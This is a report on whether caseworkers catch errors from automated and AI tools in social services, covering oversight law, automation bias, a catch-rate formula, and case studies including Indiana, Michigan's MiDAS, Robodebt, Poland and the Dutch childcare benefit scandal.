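# Human Oversight of AI Tools in Social Services: Whether Caseworkers Catch Errors and What Checking Costs Them

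## What caseworkers are asked to check, and what a check can add

Human oversight of AI tools in social services means that a person can check, change or reject what a tool produces before it takes effect. That person is usually a caseworker, a frontline worker who assesses, decides or advises on someone's case. Caseworkers do quite different jobs. A child protection social worker visits families and writes assessments of them. A hotline screener answers calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decides whether the agency will investigate. Agencies call this decision screening, and a report that leads to an investigation is "screened in". A benefits adjudicator rules on claims, while an adviser at a nonprofit helps people make claims but cannot grant them. People in all of these jobs now use software that predicts, calculates or writes, and agencies that adopt it usually assure the public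 that a person still makes the decision.

That assurance assumes that caseworkers will notice when the tool is wrong. How often they do depends on what they know, how much time they have, and what kind of mistake the tool has made.

### A caseworker's day

On 30 September 2025, the equivalent of 21,100 full-time child and family social workers in England held 321,700 cases, an average of 15.2 each, according to the Department for Education's *Children's social work workforce*. This was the lowest average since the series began in 2017, when it was 17.7. Each person counts as one case, so three siblings make three cases, and a child in the middle of court proceedings counts the same as one whose file is about to close. The count doesn't reflect complexity, which is generally thought to be increasing, as the British Association of Social Workers (BASW) noted. About a third of the social workers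 had been with their current authority for less than two years, and 14% of posts were vacant, though agency staff covered most of the gaps. A social worker checking a tool's output about a family may therefore well have taken over from a colleague, and may know the family's history mainly from the file.

Keeping the file takes up much of a caseworker's day. Caseworkers write a case note after a home visit, use their notes to write an assessment, and send the assessment to a manager and sometimes to a court. Most of this work has a deadline. Statutory guidance in England has for years allowed 45 working days for an assessment of a child's needs. In the United States, federal law gives a state 30 days to decide an ordinary application to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly called food stamps), and seven days when a household has almost no money.

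The worker is also responsible for what is in the file. A judge can question a social worker about an assessment, and in England the profession's regulator can remove that worker from the register. A claimant who loses a benefit can appeal, and the agency must then defend the adjudicator's reasons. This is also true when software supplied the number or wrote the first draft.

### Four kinds of tool, and what it takes to find an error in each

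A **risk score** is a number computed from past records that predicts an event, such as a child's removal from home within two years. Some errors in a score come from the records, such as a missing file or an allegation against a different person with the same name, and a worker who knows the family can spot those. A score can also mislead when every record behind it is right, and nobody can show that mistake when the worker sees the score, because the event lies up to two years ahead. Even the eventual outcome is limited evidence. The score expresses a likelihood, so a high score may have been reasonable even if the child stays safely at home, and the agency's decision to investigate changes what happens next. Fraud flags, which pick out benefit claims for closer scrutiny, are easier to test because the worker can investigate the claim. However, the worker sees only the flagged claims, so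 they cannot catch fraud that the tool missed.

Automated eligibility systems apply a programme's rules to a household's data and produce a decision or an amount. Each case has a right answer, which a worker can find by redoing the calculation. To do this, the worker needs to know the rules and the household's true circumstances (who lives there, what they earn, what rent they pay), and to see the data the system used. A worker who lacks any of these can only judge whether the result looks odd.

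Chatbots and drafting tools run on language models, AI systems that generate text. A caseworker might ask a chatbot whether a student qualifies for food assistance, or have a drafting tool prepare a letter or summarise a claim. A wrong answer tends to read as smoothly as a right one, so the wording does little to help the worker spot an error. To catch it, the worker must know the rule or look it up, and workers who already know the rule have less reason to ask.

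AI transcription tools record a conversation, transcribe it and draft a case note or an assessment. The caseworker checks the draft against memory, so only someone who was in the room can tell that a parent did not say what the draft attributes to them, and only while the conversation is still fresh. An important remark that the draft leaves out is harder to notice than a false sentence, because nothing on the page points to it.

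This verification work of reading, comparing and correcting adds to caseworkers' total workload unless the tool saves them at least as much time elsewhere.

### Relying too much, relying too little

For decades, psychologists have studied people who supervise machines, mostly outside social services. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) describes two forms of it in that research. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice even though evidence at hand contradicts it. A hotline screener who dismisses a worrying call because the tool gave it a low score has made something like a commission error.

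The opposite failure is under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, in which a worker rejects or ignores a correct output. It attracts less attention, perhaps because it looks like independent thinking. The same worker can make both errors, accepting a bad summary and then overriding a good recommendation. An override is any decision to depart from what the tool recommends. A high override rate therefore shows that workers often disagree with the tool, but not whether they are right to do so.

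Cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands at a given moment, affects how well caseworkers can check a tool's output. A worker with a court report due and a caller on the line has little attention to spare for verification. Accepting the tool's recommendation is also usually quicker than overriding it. Green notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. These requirements may deter careless overrides and probably deter some good ones too. A compulsory human check that almost never changes the result has become a nominal review.

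### The arithmetic of a check

A short formula makes the trade-off visible. Let *p* be the share of the tool's outputs that are correct, *k* the share of those correct outputs that the worker accepts, and *c* the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the worker notices and corrects. Then:

final accuracy = p×k + (1−p)×c

The first term counts correct outputs that survive the check, and the second counts wrong outputs that the check repairs.

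In an invented example, the tool is right 90% of the time, and the worker accepts 95% of its correct outputs and catches 30% of its errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The worker accepts 855 of the correct outputs and turns the other 45 into errors by rejecting them. Of the 100 wrong outputs, the worker corrects 30 and misses 70. In the end, 885 of the 1,000 results are correct, or 88.5%.

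Suppose a tool alone gets 90% of cases right, a worker checking the tool gets 88.5%, and the same worker unaided gets 80%. An agency that compares workers with and without the tool will find a gain of 8.5 points and may well credit human oversight, although the tool alone would have produced a gain of 10 points and the check reduced it by 1.5. A trial that compares assisted with unassisted workers is a good way to find out whether a tool is worth having, but it cannot by itself show that the check works.

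For the check to beat the tool alone, the errors it repairs must outnumber the correct outputs it spoils:

(1−p)×c > p×(1−k)

With the numbers above, 0.10 × *c* must exceed 0.045, so *c* must exceed 0.45. The worker has to catch 45% of the tool's errors to break even.

The threshold rises sharply as the tool becomes more accurate. If the tool is right only 70% of the time and *k* stays at 0.95, a catch rate of about 12% is enough. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the worker must catch 95% of its errors. Above about 95.2% accuracy, no catch rate is enough, because the worker rejects more correct outputs than the tool makes errors. Checking a very accurate tool therefore improves results only if the worker hardly ever rejects a correct output.

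The formula treats every rejected correct output as an error. That is right for a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting the right answer means choosing the wrong one. For a letter or a legal answer it overstates the errors, because a worker can reject a good draft and write another good one. If the worker gets 80% of those rejected cases right anyway, 36 of the 45 wrongly rejected outputs no longer count as errors, accuracy rises to 0.921, and the break-even catch rate falls from 0.45 to 0.09. The 80% is probably generous, because a worker who rejects a correct answer is likely to be confused about that question. The formula also counts all errors alike, although a missed case of abuse is very different from a needless home visit. For risk scores, *p* and *c* are hard to measure because nobody can tell at the time which outputs are wrong. They can be measured for chatbots, and an experiment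 with caseworkers in Los Angeles has produced figures.

### What European law requires

Two European laws bear most directly on the person doing the checking. The older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right under Article 22, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, "solely" would let an agency avoid the rule by adding a person who clicks "approve". European data protection authorities anticipated this, and said in guidance quoted by Green that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

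According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a European Commission proposal of November 2025 would amend Article 22 to let organisations treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. The amendment would probably have little effect on benefit decisions, which rest on statute rather than contract. It is not yet law. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported on 22 October 2026 that the member states had only just settled their position for negotiations with the European Parliament.

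The newer law is the EU's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page that carries the text as amended to July 2026, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. Most of this governs how the provider builds and supplies the system. The agency that uses it has a separate duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

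Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that workers must catch. An agency could train its staff, warn them about automation bias, and give them full power to override the tool, and they could still miss most of the errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards for when oversight is "effective" are lacking and that tests of compliance will be hard to design.

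These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the category that includes public benefits. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare office that installs a tool in 2027 could run it for more than two years before Article 14 applies to it. The same regulation relaxed the Act's general training duty. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they need only take measures to support its development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

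Coverage is uneven across the four kinds of tool. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies as high-risk any system that evaluates a person's eligibility for essential benefits or flags applications for possible fraud, and a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an individual claim. It exempts a tool that transcribes and summarises an interview, provided the case handler was present and can check the summary. The exemption rests on the assumption that being able to check is protection enough. None of the examples about public benefits and services concerns a child protection risk score, and it is not obvious that deciding to investigate a family counts as evaluating eligibility. The Commission's wider classification guidelines were still in draft when consultation closed in July 2026, so these classifications could still change.

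### Ben Green's argument against relying on the check

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that the human decision-maker keeps discretion, including documents from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about its child welfare risk score. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which in practice means that the person can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and also weighs other information. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

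One flaw in human oversight policies is that people cannot do what the policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions has no effect where a person already signs off, as is usual in child welfare. Discretion helps only if people override the algorithm when they should, and in most of the studies reviewed they do not. Much of this evidence comes from other occupations. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and London police officers greatly overestimated the reliability of a facial recognition system's matches. The additional requirements for "meaningful" oversight also help little. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify.

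Green also gives a reason to expect this result, drawn from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making the predictions themselves. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which the better the tool is, the better a check has to be to add anything.

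The other flaw is political. Green argues that because oversight sounds like a safeguard, it lets agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to fix or abandon, and shifts the blame for failures onto frontline workers. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" subject to human review. Green would have agencies improve or stop using any tool that needs frequent overrides to be safe. Before adopting a tool, they would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval for that justification.

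There are reasons to be cautious about Green's argument. Very little of the evidence came from social services, and the one child welfare study he cites on the point counts against him, because it found that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's errors. He calls it an open empirical question how far better design could help, and names some promising measures, such as having people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He also wrote before caseworkers had chatbots and AI note-taking tools, and they may find it easier to spot an error in a paragraph about a family they have just visited than an error in a score.

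Still, the claim can be tested. Overriding "in detrimental ways" means that people spoil correct outputs more often than they fix wrong ones, as the invented worker did by spoiling 45 and fixing 30. Any agency whose caseworkers reliably fix more outputs than they spoil is a counterexample. It would not answer the political charge, because Green holds that even dependable oversight would let agency leaders and vendors escape responsibility for the tools they chose.

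## Indiana, Michigan and Australia: automation that removed the caseworker's check

Green's argument concerns checks that are formally required but catch few errors. Governments in Indiana, Michigan and Australia instead removed caseworkers from much of the process, expecting to save money and find more fraud or overpayment. All three later abandoned this approach.

None of these systems was AI in the current sense. Indiana's consisted mostly of online forms, scanned documents and call centres. Michigan's and Australia's compared wage records with benefit claims under fixed, human-written rules. Robodebt, the Australian scheme, was "not technically an AI system", as the lawyer Raymond Sun put it in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Caseworkers face much the same problem, though, because checking a formula takes the same knowledge and authority as checking a language model.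 But a fixed rule makes the same mistake in every case with the same circumstances, which ought to make its errors easier to catch, since one alert worker could in principle expose thousands of them.

### Indiana: a queue in place of a caseworker

Before October 2007, families in Indiana applied for SNAP, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF, a small cash benefit) through a caseworker at the county welfare office. Each caseworker had a fixed list of families, met them face to face and took them through the whole application. This help also served as an informal check, because a caseworker who knew a family was well placed to notice that a pay slip was missing and ask for it.

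Governor Mitch Daniels said in 2006 that "high error rates" and fraud plagued this system. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports, however, that Indiana's SNAP error rates in 2007 were slightly above the national average and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. Officials also worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud. One caseworker had helped members of a church congregation take $62,000. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres.

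Under the new system, people applied online or by telephone. Workers took tasks from a computerised queue, so nobody was responsible for a whole case, and a caller reached a different operator each time. IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so clients had to resubmit documents that the county office already held on paper. A single missing document could be enough for a denial. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the family's denial notice did not identify the mistake. Wu and Meyer draw on a 2018 book by Virginia Eubanks, who reported about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009.

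The contract left final eligibility decisions with the state, so some human oversight remained. But state officials deciding from an electronic file could not see a pay slip that nobody had scanned, and the caseworker who might have remembered receiving it no longer had the case. The call centre workers, many of whom had too little training, fell so far behind that they sometimes recommended premature denials to make their work look timely. A family denied this way had to reapply or appeal, and either could take months.

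The complaint Indiana filed when it sued IBM in 2010 describes a woman in hospital with terminal cancer who missed an interview to renew her Medicaid, called to explain, and lost her benefits anyway. It also describes a deaf applicant who was required to do an interview by telephone. Indiana selected both examples as a party to the dispute.

Indiana stopped the rollout in January 2009, after it had reached 59 of 92 counties, and cancelled the contract that December. The state then moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave people more chances to meet a caseworker in person.

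Because the rollout stopped partway, Wu and Meyer could compare the automated counties with the rest. They linked the records of nearly three million benefit recipients to tax data and used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in enrolment in the automated counties and subtracts the change in the others over the same months. A simple before-and-after comparison would have hidden much of the loss, because the 2008 recession was pushing SNAP enrolment up across the state. Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their SNAP enrolment did move in parallel before the rollout, once Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties. The table gives enrolment in the automated counties relative to the rest.

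| Programme | One year after rollout | Average over three years | Six years after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 15% lower | 10.1% lower | 3% lower (not statistically significant) |
| TANF | 24% lower | 19.0% lower | No difference |
| Medicaid | 4% lower | 2.8% lower | 2% lower |

The Medicaid estimates are the least certain. The three-year figure is not statistically significant in a stricter test that accounts for other things counties in the same rollout wave may have had in common.

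Enrolment fell more in some programmes than in others, mainly because of how often people had to prove their eligibility again. TANF recipients did this every six months and Medicaid recipients usually once a year. Among people who were receiving all three benefits before the change, TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid hardly at all. These were the same people, so the obvious explanation is that each extra time through the new process was another chance to lose the benefit.

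The 15% fall in SNAP enrolment does not mean that 15% of decisions were wrong, since some of the people who left the rolls may have been ineligible. But those who left SNAP in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower than those who left elsewhere, and 5.1% higher rates of disability, which is not what one would expect if the new system were removing people who didn't need help. Targeting improved among new entrants, who were poorer than before, apparently because better-off applicants gave up. The study cannot separate the effect of losing the caseworker from the effects of the other changes, including jammed telephone lines and lost paperwork, and a better-run call centre would presumably have done less harm.

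### Michigan: 85% wrong without a person, 44% wrong with one

Workers and former employers often disagree about an unemployment claim. When they do, an adjudicator ordinarily questions one or both of them before deciding, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). A finding of fraud also requires judging that the claimant intended to deceive and did not just make a mistake.

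From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan let a $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide tens of thousands of fraud cases. MiDAS looked for signs of fraud in claims, and in many cases it issued both the finding and the penalty with no employee involved. Theresa Martin, who had drawn benefits in 2013 while underemployed, told Northern Express that she simply received a bill for almost $9,000. She was later exonerated. According to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a fault in importing data meant that accusations were often based on incomplete information.

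The 93% in that title, which has become the best-known number about MiDAS, comes from a partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. That review covered 22,427 computer-only cases, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). By August 2017 the agency had reviewed 40,195 findings that the computer made alone and reversed 85% of them. It had also reviewed 22,589 findings in cases that the computer started and then referred to an investigator, and reversed 44%.

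The proper comparison is between 85% and 44%, which are both final results. People often compare the 44% with the 93%, which is a partial result from the first batch of computer-only cases. If that batch is part of the final total, the agency must have reversed only about 75% of the computer-only cases it reviewed later, so the first batch was not typical.

"Wrong" here also means only that the agency reversed a finding of *fraud*. The agency said that in most of these cases the claimant had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. It had an interest in saying so, and Bridge Michigan has described the 40,000 people flagged as having made valid claims. On either account, the computer was very bad at determining intent.

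The drop from 85% to 44% does not measure the value of human oversight, because the investigators did not receive a random sample of cases and the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. The 22,589 cases therefore leave out errors that investigators caught when they checked a flag and cleared the claimant.

The published figures are consistent with very different catch rates. Suppose investigators never cleared anyone who was guilty, and 85 of every 100 flags sent to them were wrong, as in the computer-only cases. For 44% of the surviving findings to be wrong, about 12 wrong findings must have survived alongside the 15 right ones. The investigators would then have caught 73 of the 85 errors, or about 86%. But if only 44% of the flags sent to them were wrong in the first place, they would have caught none of the errors.

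The figures do show that close to 10,000 wrong findings of fraud got past some kind of human involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published when the review of these cases was about half finished, attributed 72% of the reversals to one practice. Employers report wages quarterly and claimants report them weekly. The agency had spread the quarterly wages evenly across the quarter, so a person who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been earning in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct, because the error was in the agency's rule.

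Another 22.5% of the reversals rested on information that the agency did not have when it made the decision. In two-thirds of those cases, staff got the information by contacting the claimant. An investigator working only from the screen could not have caught these errors, but one with time to make a phone call might have.

Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a federal court settlement made the change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond Michigan. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of unemployment insurance across the United States, found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones.

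### Australia: how Robodebt made a debt out of irregular pay

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records for years before Robodebt. When the two disagreed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment.

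Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, reversed this. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the overview of the new process by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023. Software found a mismatch, and the department sent the recipient a letter telling them to explain it online. If the recipient did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, recalculated the benefit and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The same happened to the many people who logged on and confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct. Nobody had warned them how the department would use their answer.

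An invented example with simplified benefit rules shows where the false debt comes from. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights from July to December, a total of $26,000, and claims no benefit in that time. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the financial year on a benefit of $550 a fortnight, truthfully reporting no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to every payment and owes nothing.

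Her employer, however, has reported $26,000 for the whole financial year. The averaging goes as follows:

- Income per fortnight: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000
- Reduction in benefit: 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450
- "Overpayment": $450 × 13 = $5,850
- With a 10% penalty: $6,435

The calculation moves half of her wages into months when she had none. It also removes those wages from the months when she was working, but she gets no credit for that because she wasn't claiming then. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, the averaging would have been accurate. This is why officers had occasionally used it before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady.

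The department had good reason to expect problems. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, though some of the differences may have been small, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, also advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, so averaging would be the usual outcome rather than a last resort. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

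The department publicly answered critics with a different figure, reporting that about 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. The press called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy. Most of the debts in the 80% were calculated using the averaging whose reliability was in question, so counting them could not show whether the averaging was reliable.

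The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged data in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that such data could not establish a debt. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of six people referred to it over the scheme had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

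### Staff who saw the errors and could not correct them

Robodebt kept some staff in the process but removed their authority to investigate. A whistle-blower from Centrelink, the department's benefits service, reported in January 2017 that officers "are not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence they already held. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the passage, along with a list of errors. One was counting the same income twice when the software failed to match an employer's name, a kind of mistake an officer could have caught in minutes with the old file open.

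Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, tried to have the method changed. The Canberra Times reported that she told the Commission staff had once been directed to check discrepancies, and that the scheme had moved this burden to recipients. In early 2016 she raised her concerns with her supervisor and a help desk, then with her director. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Commission found that the department head failed to engage with what she had written. Her warning might have exposed thousands of errors, and she raised it through every proper channel before the online scheme was a year old, but she had no power to change the method.

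The history of the manual step suggests that a human check would not have been enough. Before the online system was ready, employees ran the scheme manually in 2015 and 2016. They still treated the tax data as sufficient evidence when a recipient did not reply, and the use of averaging rose dramatically. In early 2017, after weeks of terrible press, the minister restored a manual step before any averaged debt could be raised. The Commission regarded this as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns had been valid. The scheme nevertheless ran for more than two more years because the person at the manual step, like the Michigan investigators, was following instructions that contained the error. The policy still accepted averaged income as proof.

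Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, notes that several anonymous public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the public service. A later inquiry into officials' conduct, reported by SBS, described intimidating senior leaders and a culture where employees felt unable to raise risks. It also found that some managers had passed unsustainable workloads to junior staff. The Commission called early 2017 a frenetically busy and stressful time for many in the department. This evidence is testimony rather than a measurement of burnout. The strain came from political pressure for savings as well as from the software.

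The consequences were worse for recipients. The Commission wrote that the scheme made many people "feel like criminals" and traumatised them "on the off-chance they might owe money". The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them. Some of the deaths led to internal reviews of the individual cases, but none led the department to review the scheme as a whole.

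### The work that came back

Under Robodebt, someone still had to establish what people had earned, and that job fell first to recipients. They had to find payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to push people online, but those who could not make sense of the online system called or complained anyway.

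Large numbers of temporary employees then had to deal with the enquiries. Renée Leon, who became head of the department in September 2017, told the Commission that the government had to give up the idea of doing almost all reviews online. It did not want to employ more public servants, so from 2018 the department used labour hire companies. These workers received the cases that the software could not settle, which are likely to be the harder ones. Leon also described difficulties in bringing in the new workers. The extra staffing was part of the reason the government never made the promised savings.

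Michigan's automated findings similarly left the agency with work to do later. It had to re-examine 62,784 cases in 2016 and 2017, on top of 4,955 that had already gone through appeals. In the cases that rested on averaged wages, reviewers asked employers for a weekly breakdown and often struggled to get one. An adjudicator could have asked roughly the same question at the start, when the payroll records were fresh. Refunds came to more than $20.8 million. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the state's auditor wanted the agency to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. Unexplained accusations also lead to calls and appeals.

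Appeals might have served as a warning, since each one put the facts of a case before an independent reviewer. In Australia, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some Robodebt decisions from 2016 because average income is not evidence of what a person earned in a given fortnight. The department obtained better evidence for the person who appealed and kept averaging income for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

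The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, give them a way to report problems, have managers respond to those reports, and provide more social workers to support recipients and employees. Where government automates decisions, the commission called for a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and publication of the rules so outside experts can examine them. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. None of them requires a person to check each automated decision before it takes effect.

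## Poland, the Netherlands and Britain: reviews that seldom change the result

Between 2014 and 2019 a computer sorted unemployed people in Poland into three categories, and clerks could change the result but hardly ever did. Critics took this as a sign that the check was nominal. It may well have been, but clerks would also have left the results alone if the results were nearly always right. The same question comes up in the Netherlands and Britain, where officials reviewed benefit claims that a model had flagged as risky.

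### Poland: a category the clerk could change

Poland's labour ministry introduced the scoring system in May 2014 to decide who got what help from local labour offices. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the tool, describes how frontline workers interviewed each person using a computer. They recorded facts such as age, disability and place of residence, and asked about the person's readiness to work. The software converted the answers into points and used the points to assign the person one of three "profiles of assistance".

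The system classed people in the first profile as almost ready for a job, and they mostly got job offers and advice. The second profile offered the widest choice, including training and subsidised work. The third was for people classed as furthest from employment, and it offered a narrow set of special programmes that many offices did not run. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help. A clerk who moved someone from the third profile to the second could therefore give them access to training when they might otherwise have got no help.

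The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks had changed well under 1% of the computed profiles. It gave three reasons, none of which depends on whether the profile was right: clerks had too little time to go into the details, feared having to justify a change, and trusted the computer to be objective.

But the figure includes only formal changes. The clerk also ran the interview and entered the answers, so a clerk who thought someone needed training could have got them the second profile by recording a doubtful answer generously, without overriding anything. An analysis published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, concluded that how automatic such a tool becomes depends above all on how people use it, whatever its designers intended.

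*Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that the law said only that there would be three profiles with different services, not how the tool would assign them. The ministry treated the scoring rules as confidential until a court ruled against it. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) later traced the discrepancies and behind-the-scenes decisions in the algorithm's development. A clerk seeing one unemployed person at a time was badly placed to notice such a fault, much like the staff at Robodebt's manual step.

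In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged profiling before the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use. The tribunal agreed in 2018, and its decision did not depend on whether the clerks' check had worked. The government abandoned profiling the next year because of the ruling.

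### The Netherlands: a high score without a reason

For several years, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for the childcare benefit it pays by their risk of being inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls this the risk classification model. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review. The official knew that the score was high but was not told why.

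DutchNews.nl (2021), citing Amnesty's research, reported that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Suppose an application gets a high risk score mainly because the mother is not a Dutch citizen. The official opens the file and finds a contract with a childminder, some invoices and a record of hours. If they knew that the score rested on citizenship, they could dismiss the flag at once. Otherwise, they will probably assume that something odd in the figures triggered it, and keep looking. A missing signature then seems to confirm the flag. If nothing turns up, the official cannot tell whether the model was wrong or they missed something, because they cannot see why the application was flagged.

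Closer checks could harm families because of how the authority applied the law. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, described an all-or-nothing practice in which parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. An official could find a real but trivial fault, apply the rule as instructed, and ruin a household. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud, with ethnic minorities disproportionately affected. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

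Many of the worst-hit families came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing their childminding agency, not because of the model. The all-or-nothing rule applied to them too, and a better explanation of the score would not have made the rule less harsh.

### Experiments on whose advice people follow

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands and published them in 2022 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about the employment of fictional teachers, a task from outside social services. They saw a prediction about the teachers and other information that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to algorithms more than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more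 often.

It did not in either the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second experiment also tested what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a group stereotype about the person being assessed. Participants showed this tendency, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert.

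The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study had no sample of civil servants from before the scandal, so they may never have behaved like the participants in the second experiment.

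The experiments found no automation bias, but they compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so people who followed both far too often would show no difference. They therefore provide little evidence of how often caseworkers catch errors. If selective adherence occurs in real offices, an office could have a respectable override rate overall because its staff often question flags on people like themselves, even though they accept flags on minorities. An agency would have to break the rate down by group to detect this.

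### Britain: reviewers who don't know that a model chose the case

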